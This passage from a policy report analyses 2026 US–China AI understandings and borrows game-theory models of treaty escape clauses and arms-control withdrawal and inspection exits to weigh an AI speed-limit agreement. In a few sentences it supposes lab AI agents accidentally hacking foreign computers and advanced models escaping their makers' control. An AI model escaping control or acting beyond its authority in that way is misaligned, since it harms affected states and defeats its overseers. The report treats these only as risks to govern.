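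Other objections concerned the companies' motives, and they don't fit together well. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes Trump asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, thought the rules would instead protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Sacks also told the companies that they could slow down on their own and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, as Trump said the country would. The administration dismissed this risk for companies even though it considered the same risk decisive for the country.

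Suspicion about Anthropic's motives is still fair. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, so a slower race would have suited it. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. A company's interest in a proposal is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

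Trump also had reasons that had little to do with China. Garekar points out that he regards lightly regulated AI as a boost to the economy. When his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it did not suggest that the US would lose the AI race as a result. The administration seems to object more to restraint it doesn't control than to restraint in general.

China also objected, for its own reasons. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei had warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he called on everyone to promote open and inclusive AI development together. Neither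 government took up the speed limit, and each could cite the other's attitude as a reason not to.

The companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump said he would create a ten-person board to oversee safety. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes outside scrutiny, which does little to slow development, but omits the slower pace that had been the point of the proposal.

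In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The first three would mostly make existing promises compulsory. The race argument is meant to defeat the fourth, the speed limit.

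### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in late September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the understanding twelve days after Trump, who wanted to beat China, said that whoever wins AI wins. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons with the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The first meeting was due by November.

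China confirmed the main points in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls light on details. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Berkowitz points out that the two governments did not make clear what counts as an incident or what each would tell the other. The most embarrassing incidents are the hardest to report. If an American laboratory's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, the United States could not report it without revealing what its systems could do and how it had lost control of them. With no agreed list of incidents and no deadline, it could stay silent without breaking any promise. A channel can still prevent a disaster if both sides want to use it, for instance to explain that an attack was not deliberate.

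In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after returning. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the United States tightened controls on Chinese access to computing power.

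These understandings show that rivals can reach some agreements before one of them has won, contrary to the crude version of the race argument. They are consistent with McBride and Thierer's position, which approved of dialogue but opposed binding limits, because neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build or how fast. The two sides agreed where restraint meant giving up little and where an accident could hurt them both.

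The November understanding is broader than the one on nuclear weapons that Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, but much less clear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second promise covers far less, and he did not say what makes an action major. A cyberattack that shuts down a port might or might not qualify. It is also unclear what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision, and either government could cite that officer as proof that it had kept its word.

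## When an escape clause sustains an agreement and when it destroys it

The understandings that the United States and China reached in 2026 are so vague that neither government needs a way out of them. A firmer agreement would have to allow for times when one side badly wants to break it. Economists have studied this problem in trade, where a government may promise low tariffs and then face angry steelworkers just before an election. They model an agreement as a game that the same governments play repeatedly, with nobody to enforce their promises.

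### The price of getting out

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, imagine two countries that set trade barriers against each other. In any one period they face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does best if it alone raises barriers, but both are worse off if both raise them than if neither does. Because the game repeats, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. That threat is enough to keep both cooperating if governments care about the future and the temptation to cheat never gets too large.

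But the temptation to cheat varies, because in every period a shock, such as a surge of imports or a change in technology, makes the firms that want protection more or less powerful. A government knows how much pressure it is under now, but not how much the other government is under or what either will face later. Eventually one of them comes under enough pressure that it cheats, and the punishment ends an agreement that both would have liked to keep.

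Rosendorff and Milner therefore add an escape clause. A government may break the rule for one period if it openly accepts a penalty, *k*, and then returns to complying. The other government doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A government complies when the temptation to break the rule is smaller than *k*, and uses the clause when the temptation is larger. But if *k* is greater than what the future of the agreement is worth to a government, that government will cheat under heavy pressure instead of accepting the penalty.

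If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use the clause constantly, and the agreement survives without achieving much. If the penalty is too high, they never use the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. Two identical governments would agree on a penalty between these extremes. Nobody has to impose it by force, since a government that wants the agreement to continue has its own reason to bear it. An international body only has to confirm that the government has done so and tell the others.

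Rosendorff and Milner also think that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The longer an agreement will last, the more its opening terms matter and the harder governments bargain over them. Governments can bargain a little less hard if they know that the terms will be flexible later.

As evidence that penalties affect how often governments use an escape clause, they compare two ways of protecting an industry under the GATT. Governments invoked the clause on import surges, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They imposed or sought duties on unfairly cheap imports, for which they owed no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The clause on import surges also set a higher standard of proof, so penalties may not explain the whole difference. The GATT's security exception fits the theory less well, because it carried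 no formal penalty, yet for decades governments seem to have limited their use of it for fear that others would imitate them. No treaty sets the strength of an informal deterrent like that, and since 2018 it has not been enough.

### When only the government knows its reasons

A government that invokes national security usually knows things that its partners don't. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) model this kind of private information in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*. The governments in their model promise to keep tariffs under a ceiling, as WTO members do. Each government's concern for its import-competing producers changes at random from one period to the next, and only that government observes the change.

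Bagwell and Staiger prove that a treaty with a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times is no better than a treaty with a single ceiling if each government decides which times it is in. Whenever a government wants a tariff above the low ceiling, it will declare exceptional times and nobody can contradict it, so the low ceiling has no effect. The proof carries over easily to a self-judging security clause, which also depends on a statement that only the government making it can check.

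The remedy is to give a government something to lose by making the statement. One way is to fix the emergency tariff at exactly one level, so high that only a government under real pressure would want it. Another is to make the government pay its trading partner an amount that rises with the tariff. If both governments are patient enough, these payments can lead them to choose the jointly best tariffs in every period.

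Bagwell and Staiger also study a rule that bars a government from using the clause in two consecutive periods, which gives it a reason to save the clause for when it matters. They show that this can work better than a single ceiling, but they prove the gain only under fairly special conditions: governments are patient, the gap between the ceilings is small, and the pressures are all about equally likely. Under a WTO rule of this kind, a government that protects an industry against an import surge must then wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting it again. The agreement containing this rule also dropped the right to compensation for the first three years of protection, and Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the waiting period may partly make up for that.

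### Proof instead of payment

Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, assume instead that a government can prove its claim, at a cost, and that governments do not pay each other. An investigation shows everyone how much pressure the government is really under. The best treaty in their model lets governments do as they like below a ceiling and go above it only with proof. It also allows fewer escapes than governments would choose, because each government weighs its own gain and ignores the harm to others.

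When emergencies are easier to prove, a treaty can set a tighter ceiling, or at least never needs a looser one. A treaty that offers no practical way to prove an emergency has to give governments more freedom in ordinary times. Requiring proof is also more useful, up to a point, when a country's interests are further from the common interest. A large importer can push down world prices at the expense of foreign exporters, so letting it judge for itself does more damage. Beshkar and Bond find some support for this in data from 114 countries between 1996 and 2009. The estimated chance that an importing country ever used an import-surge measure was 0.2% in sectors where it had little market power and 0.7% in sectors where it had a lot. On another measure of market power, the estimates were 0.05% and 1%.

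Rivals in AI have widely different interests, since much of what one gains from a lead is the other's loss. On this reasoning, they should have very little freedom to judge their own security claims.

In these models, political pressure on a government mostly arises independently of the agreement's rules. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that conclusions about escape clauses change when the rules affect that pressure. They seem likely to affect it in the case of AI, because if a security claim can lift a limit on training, developers have a reason to supply their government with security claims.

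### A worked example

A small numerical example, invented for this report, illustrates how the price works.

Two states have agreed not to train AI models beyond a certain size. If both comply, each gets 3 per period. If one exceeds the limit, it gains *s* and the other loses 3. The value of *s* is drawn at random each period, with all values from 0 to 4 equally likely. An escape clause lets a state exceed the limit if it pays the other *k*.

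A state uses the clause whenever *s* is larger than *k*, which happens with probability (4 − *k*)/4. Averaged over all periods, its own use earns it (4 − *k*)²/8 after the payment. The other state uses the clause just as often, and each time the first state loses 3 and receives *k*. Each state's average payoff per period is therefore

3 + (4 − *k*)²/8 + (*k* − 3)(4 − *k*)/4.

The agreement must also hold without a court to enforce it. Suppose any breach without payment ends it for good, after which both states take the step every period and average a payoff of 2. Whether a state cheats depends on its *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A state with a discount factor of 0.8 treats a payoff of 1 next period as worth 0.8 now.

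| Price *k* | How often each state uses the clause | Average payoff | Lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 2 | Any, but it achieves nothing |
| 1 | 75% of periods | 2.625 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.125 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Never, as under a flat ban | 3 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from comparing what a state gains by cheating once with what it loses afterwards. Under a flat ban, a state gains at most 4 by cheating and loses 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of *d*, that loss is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which reaches 4 when *d* is 0.8. With a price of 3, cheating saves a state at most 3, because it could have paid and taken the step anyway. It also loses more afterwards, 1.125 per period, so a discount factor of about 0.73 is enough.

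Below 0.8, the flat ban fails in every period, not only when temptation is greatest. Because each state expects the other to cheat sometimes, the agreement is worth less to both, and smaller temptations are enough to make them cheat. With these numbers, this continues until nothing is left of the agreement.

### What the price has to do

If states can invoke a self-judging clause without penalty, and they use every right they have, both take the step every period, even when the state taking it gains only 0.1 and the other loses 3. Each ends up with 2, the same as with no treaty, although neither has violated it.

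The best level of compensation is 3, equal to the harm the step does to the other state. A state that must compensate for the whole harm acts only when its own gain is larger, which is also when the two states together come out ahead. Rebalancing in trade is meant to require roughly this level of compensation.

Less patient governments need a smaller penalty for using the escape clause, as Rosendorff and Milner also find. They conclude that a small enough penalty can keep even very impatient governments cooperating. In this example it can't, because an agreement that is very easy to escape is hardly worth keeping. Cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 8/(14 − *k*), where *k* is the penalty, so no penalty works if the discount factor is below about 0.57.

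A state that uses an exception may have to pay compensation, and may also face retaliation, a damaged reputation and delay. Of these, only compensation reliably helps the state that was harmed. If a state using the clause lost 3 in reputation and the other received nothing, the average payoff would fall from 3.125 to about 2.4, well below that of a flat ban. Governments that count on reputation to keep security claims in check are therefore relying on a worse penalty than compensation.

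A tribunal can also deter states from invoking the clause. If it reviews a claim with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *qF*, so a 50% chance of paying the other state 6 deters as well as a certain payment of 3. At the WTO, however likely a panel is to rule, *F* is close to zero for a state that can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Delay also weakens deterrence. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.8 treats a penalty of 3 due in four years as equivalent to a penalty of about 1.2 today.

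Good-faith review penalizes only insincere claims. A state that honestly expected to gain 1 from the step would pass the review without penalty, even though the other state would lose 3.

Limiting how often states can use the clause helps, but less than requiring payment to use it. Suppose a state can use the clause for free, but not twice in a row. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would hold back whenever its gain from using the clause was below about 1. The average payoff would be about 2.8, much better than with an unlimited free clause but still worse than with a flat ban. A longer waiting period would increase what a state gives up by using the clause.

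If the step harms the other state by 10 instead of 3, the harm exceeds any possible gain, so the best agreement has no escape clause. The flat ban also becomes easier to sustain, because each state would lose 8 per period if the agreement collapsed. A discount factor of 0.33 is then enough. In this sense, great danger helps sustain an agreement, if both governments believe in the danger and can see what the other is doing.

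Rosendorff and Milner noticed that arms control treaties rarely let a state suspend its duties temporarily, though some let it withdraw after notice. They infer that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. Another possible explanation is that negotiators saw few violations worth tolerating. AI technology and the politics around it change within months, which by Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning favors an escape clause, but the second explanation favors a flat ban because of the possible harm.

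### Where AI fits the models badly

Models of escape clauses in trade agreements depend on breaches being reversible, as when a government raises a tariff and later lowers it. A state that trains a forbidden AI model keeps what it learned, and if the model escapes control or someone publishes it, later compliance can't bring it back. Nor can a payment match the harm if nobody knows how large it is, or if the state that caused it couldn't possibly pay that much. The case for letting states pay to suspend a duty is much better when they can resume it with little lasting damage, as with a postponed inspection.

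The models also assume that each government can see when the other has cheated. If a breach comes to light only half the time, the expected punishment halves, and the flat ban in the example needs a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.80. The clause priced at 3 needs 0.84. Secrecy also undermines the clause because a government that expects to hide a breach has little reason to declare it and pay.

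A lead in AI could have the same effect as secrecy. Suppose that half the time the step puts a state so far ahead that its rival can no longer punish it. The flat ban then needs 0.89 again, or 0.94 if half of all breaches also stay hidden. An article in Lawfare describes the extreme version of this fear, in which the first country with smarter-than-human AI dominates the world "possibly forever". The article argues that a truce makes more sense the closer such a contest is, and rejects the usual conclusion that the United States must race. That argument is persuasive while neither side knows who would win, but a government that thinks it is six months from winning will find it less so.

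Even a government that cares a lot about the future may act impatiently if it expects the race to end soon. If there is a 30% chance each year that someone wins for good, after which the agreement no longer matters, the government's discount factor can't be above 0.7. The flat ban and the clause priced at 3 would then fail, but a clause priced at 2.5 would hold. Forecasts of very fast progress make an agreement more urgent but also harder to sustain.

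Beshkar and Bond have in mind an inquiry into whether imports are hurting an industry. Proving a security claim about AI could cost a government much more, because the evidence is likely to be secret intelligence. Suppose the states in the example require proof instead of payment. If proof costs 0.5, they should allow the step only when the proven gain is above 3.5, and the average payoff is 3.03, barely better than under a flat ban. If proof costs 1 or more, they should drop the clause.

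A government that pays to use an escape clause doesn't have to explain itself, and outsiders need to check only that it has paid. When a claim rests on secrets, requiring payment is therefore more practical than requiring evidence, as long as money or some other concession can make up for the harm. If neither can, and proof is also impractical, there is no good escape clause under the models.

### Whether restraint is rational for the United States and China

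Martin and Kelly (November 2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that in a prisoner's dilemma the two countries play only once, the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

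The disagreement is partly about which game the states are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them, but if its rival has none, it can take 2 from the rival. A country that builds alone ends up with 1 and its rival with −2. If both build, each has −1, and if neither does, each has 0. Each country is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does.

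Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think AI competition is closer to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best when all of them hunt the stag, so a hunter goes after a rabbit only for fear that the others will. Babic and Wong think one benefit of cooperation is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

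The damage a security clause does depends on whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a clause that can be invoked without penalty lets a government race, as it wanted to all along. In a stag hunt, neither government wants to race, but if one invokes security without explanation, the other can't tell whether it is racing and may start to race as a precaution. A penalty would also help here, because a government that accepts one shows that it intends to return to the agreement.

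Which game the states are playing depends largely on how much of the danger falls on the state that takes the step. In the numerical example, suppose the step also exposes that state to accidents with an expected loss of 2. Its net gain then ranges from −2 to 2, always less than the 3 that the other state loses. The best treaty therefore has no escape clause, and a flat ban holds if the discount factor is at least 0.67. If the expected loss from accidents is 4, no state would ever want to take the step, and the treaty makes little difference. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore most convincing if advanced AI is likely to get out of its maker's control.

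Whether the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, though, depends on what they believe. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. A leader who agrees with them and thinks accidents are unlikely faces the dilemma whatever the true risk is. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, responds to one part of this view by arguing that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge what China can do. If Vagle is right, the United States would lose less by holding back than its leaders suppose, but it doesn't follow that China would also lose less.

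The United States and China also differ from each other, whereas most of these models assume identical countries. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any slowdown that would keep it in second place for good, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal. An escape clause might persuade China to sign without that threat, because it would leave China a chance to take the lead. For the same reason, American negotiators would probably see the clause as China's way to catch up. Rosendorff and Milner leave out unequal countries, but they expect a government that special interests can easily sway to want an easier exit than one that can withstand a shock.

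University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can still make the race safer, and that the United States has a security interest in doing so even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. States have little temptation to break commitments of this kind, so the commitments need little punishment to hold and do not depend much on how the escape clause is worded.

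Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This condition matters most for actual limits. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, which would resolve much of the doubt about hidden breaches. If inspectors caught nine breaches in ten instead of five, the discount factor needed to sustain the flat ban would fall from 0.89 to 0.82.

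An auditor inside a laboratory can establish that a training run went over the limit, but not whether secret intelligence about a rival justified it. Under a self-judging clause that states can invoke without penalty, nobody would even be entitled to ask. Each state would see the other exceed the limit without breaking the agreement, and each would still end up with a payoff of 2.

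## How arms control and environmental treaties limit security exits

In arms control, as in an AI agreement, a security exception could cover every promise, so negotiators have seldom let a state break a limit and remain a member. They have more often let a state withdraw after giving notice, or bar inspectors from certain places. Some other treaties are stricter. Ozone treaties require other members to approve exemptions, and human rights treaties include duties that states may not suspend, even in an emergency.

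### Leaving to protect "supreme interests"

Arms control treaties usually take the wording of their withdrawal clauses from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reused it in 1968. Article X, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets a member withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

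The word "decides" leaves the judgement to the state that wants to withdraw, much as "it considers" does in trade law. But that state must give up the whole treaty, including any benefit from the other members' promises, and give those members a withdrawal date and a written explanation.

The United States used a clause like this to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, because each would probably have responded to the other's defences by building more missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice. In its note of 13 December 2001, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that other states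 and groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that some were prepared to use them against it. Most of these worries concerned trends that had been building for years, though they were understandable three months after the attacks of 11 September.

Joe Biden, then a senator, doubted that the threats met the treaty's test for withdrawal. He thought this would make a "nice legal argument" but wasn't sure it could stop the president (Boese, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*). Vladimir Putin found the American reasons unconvincing, because no terrorist group or rogue state had strategic missiles or was likely to get them. But in his public reply, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he accepted that the treaty gave each side a right to withdraw, and called the decision a mistake. Because the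 United States had to give reasons, critics could test its case in public, but nobody had the power to reject it.

The United States faced few consequences at first for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its allies said almost nothing, and within six months it signed a new treaty with Russia on reducing warheads. But Russia then abandoned START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) listed American missile defences among Russia's reasons for suspending another treaty. Russia may have been looking for reasons by then, but if the complaint was sincere, the American withdrawal in 2002 contributed to that suspension two decades later.

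### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons, later found discrepancies in its declarations. In February 1993 the agency demanded to see two plutonium storage sites. The next month, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the three-month notice period ended.

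The notice period worked fairly well that time. It gave the United States a deadline for talks, which led to a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea also learned that threatening to leave could win concessions.

That agreement collapsed in 2002 over evidence of a secret uranium programme. On 10 January 2003 the DPRK (North Korean) government (2003) cited a threat to its "supreme interests" and declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. It reasoned that it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003), North Korea's UN ambassador said the country had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

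Most governments thought North Korea had to give the full three months' notice again. du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, describe how little the other treaty members did during that period. China and Russia opposed Security Council involvement, and North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the notice expired, and its members "expressed their concern". A longer notice period would probably not have changed the response, since the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea's nuclear test more than three years later.

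The NPT's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Under general treaty law, a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. But the NPT doesn't require it to return the materials or knowledge it acquired, so North Korea kept what membership had helped it learn. Members have since discussed requiring a departing state to return equipment it received for peaceful use, but they haven't adopted a binding rule.

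Iran has also used the possibility of leaving the NPT as leverage. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, its top security official said a decision on withdrawal would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in November. A state under attack has a stronger claim than the United States had in 2001 that its supreme interests are in danger. Its exit could also be more dangerous, because the NPT's ordinary inspections depend on membership.

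### How much notice

Surveys sometimes misstate the notice periods for treaty withdrawal. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives six months for the NPT, but Article X requires three.

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan, 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
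| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Nobody |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Six months, or until an armed conflict ends | Five European states, 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months, or until an armed conflict ends | Nobody |

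These periods are short. Finke reports that four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, so roughly seven in ten require more notice. Governments presumably want a quick exit where staying bound could be disastrous. Japan's two years of notice under the naval treaty gave its rivals time to plan their own warships but didn't prevent a building race once the limits ended.

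The two treaties that bar a state from leaving during an armed conflict take the opposite approach to Article XXI, which lists war among the grounds for an exception. A ban on leaving in wartime is hardest to keep for the states with the best reasons to leave, as Ukraine has shown. Ukraine had joined the Mine Ban Treaty but Russia had not, and in 2025 Ukraine wanted to use mines against the Russian invasion. It could not leave while the fighting lasted, so it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension either, and some other members objected.

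### Suspension and expiry

Russia had also suspended New START two years earlier, although it had a right to withdraw. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, and let each side make 18 inspections a year. The withdrawal clause in the *New START Treaty* uses the supreme-interests formula with three months' notice, and doesn't mention suspension.

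In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START. It argued that the United States had materially breached the treaty and that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it, in Ukraine and elsewhere, were a fundamental change of circumstances. General treaty law recognises both grounds, but the second requires an unforeseen change that radically transforms the duties still to be performed. The duties to count and limit warheads were the same in 2023 as in 2010. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the United States then withheld some of its own data as a reversible countermeasure meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

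When Russia suspended the treaty, it ended the inspections but said it would keep to the limits on numbers, and the United States promised the same. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from those limits after three months. Suspension thus let each side keep the benefit of the other's restraint, although without inspections each had to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, Russia said that neither side was bound any longer. Six days later, its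 foreign minister told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

An expiry date is the easiest of these exits to use, since neither government has to cite an emergency or accept blame for ending the treaty. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), a far weaker step than a limit on warheads.

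### Keeping inspectors out

A state can also escape much of a treaty without leaving it, by restricting what inspectors see. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, given that inspectors might also spy, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

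Treaties that provide for inspections usually contain exits for sensitive sites, and a state can stretch them, as Russia did with New START. The treaty's protocol let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. In August 2022, six months before it suspended its participation in the treaty, Russia exempted *all* its facilities, saying that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. Inspections, which had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, never resumed.

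The NPT has a narrower gap that states accepted openly. It forbids non-nuclear states from making bombs, but Article III applies IAEA inspections only to "peaceful nuclear activities". Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as powering submarines. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material, keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition, and agree with the agency on reporting and on how long inspections will stop. The agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

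Canada considered using the provision for submarines in the 1980s but cancelled its programme. Australia will probably be the first to use it, for the submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help. It began negotiating terms with the IAEA in 2023. The American submarines it expects to buy run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for them, and it will receive the reactors as sealed units, which would make it very hard to divert the uranium secretly.

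The main worry is the precedent that Australia's terms would set for other countries. Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on its planned submarine in 2022. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors eventually. A country that makes its own fuel could remove material from inspection at several stages while it is still usable in a bomb. If the agency demands strict terms from Australia, it can ask the same of later applicants, but if it accepts loose terms because it trusts Australia, it will find it harder to refuse them to a country it trusts less.

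The United States has a much broader exclusion. Its additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, gives inspectors wider access but excludes "activities with direct national security significance" and associated places and information. The United States decides which activities qualify. The wording goes back to 1967, when President Johnson offered to open civilian American plants to inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons had complained that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage, and he wanted to show that American companies would bear the same burden.

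This exclusion does little harm because the NPT doesn't require the United States to accept inspections at all, and everyone knows it has nuclear weapons. The standard additional protocol for non-nuclear states contains no such exclusion. If it did, a state could hide a weapons programme by invoking national security.

### Managed access to suspicious sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it harder for states to hide violations. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a *challenge inspection* at any site on the other's territory, and the inspected state can't refuse. Only the executive council of the convention's organisation can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

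The inspected state can protect its secrets through *managed access*. It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, and let inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals. It can also limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. But if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. For example, a state could cover a secret aircraft in a hangar and still let inspectors test the air and floor for nerve agents.

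Under managed access, a state that claims secrecy must negotiate with inspectors over what evidence it will provide. Britain and others practised this at their own military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would retaliate by requesting an inspection of them. The possibility of a challenge inspection may also have deterred violations, but that would be hard to show, especially since Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

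The 1998 American act that implements the convention lets the president override the procedure by denying any inspection in the United States that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. No president appears to have used this power. A refusal would violate the convention, which has no such exception, and a domestic statute doesn't excuse a breach of a treaty. The law's supporters could argue that managed access might fail at some extremely sensitive site, but the law still weakens the American position in advance, because a country that refused American inspectors could cite it.

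### Exemptions that other states approve

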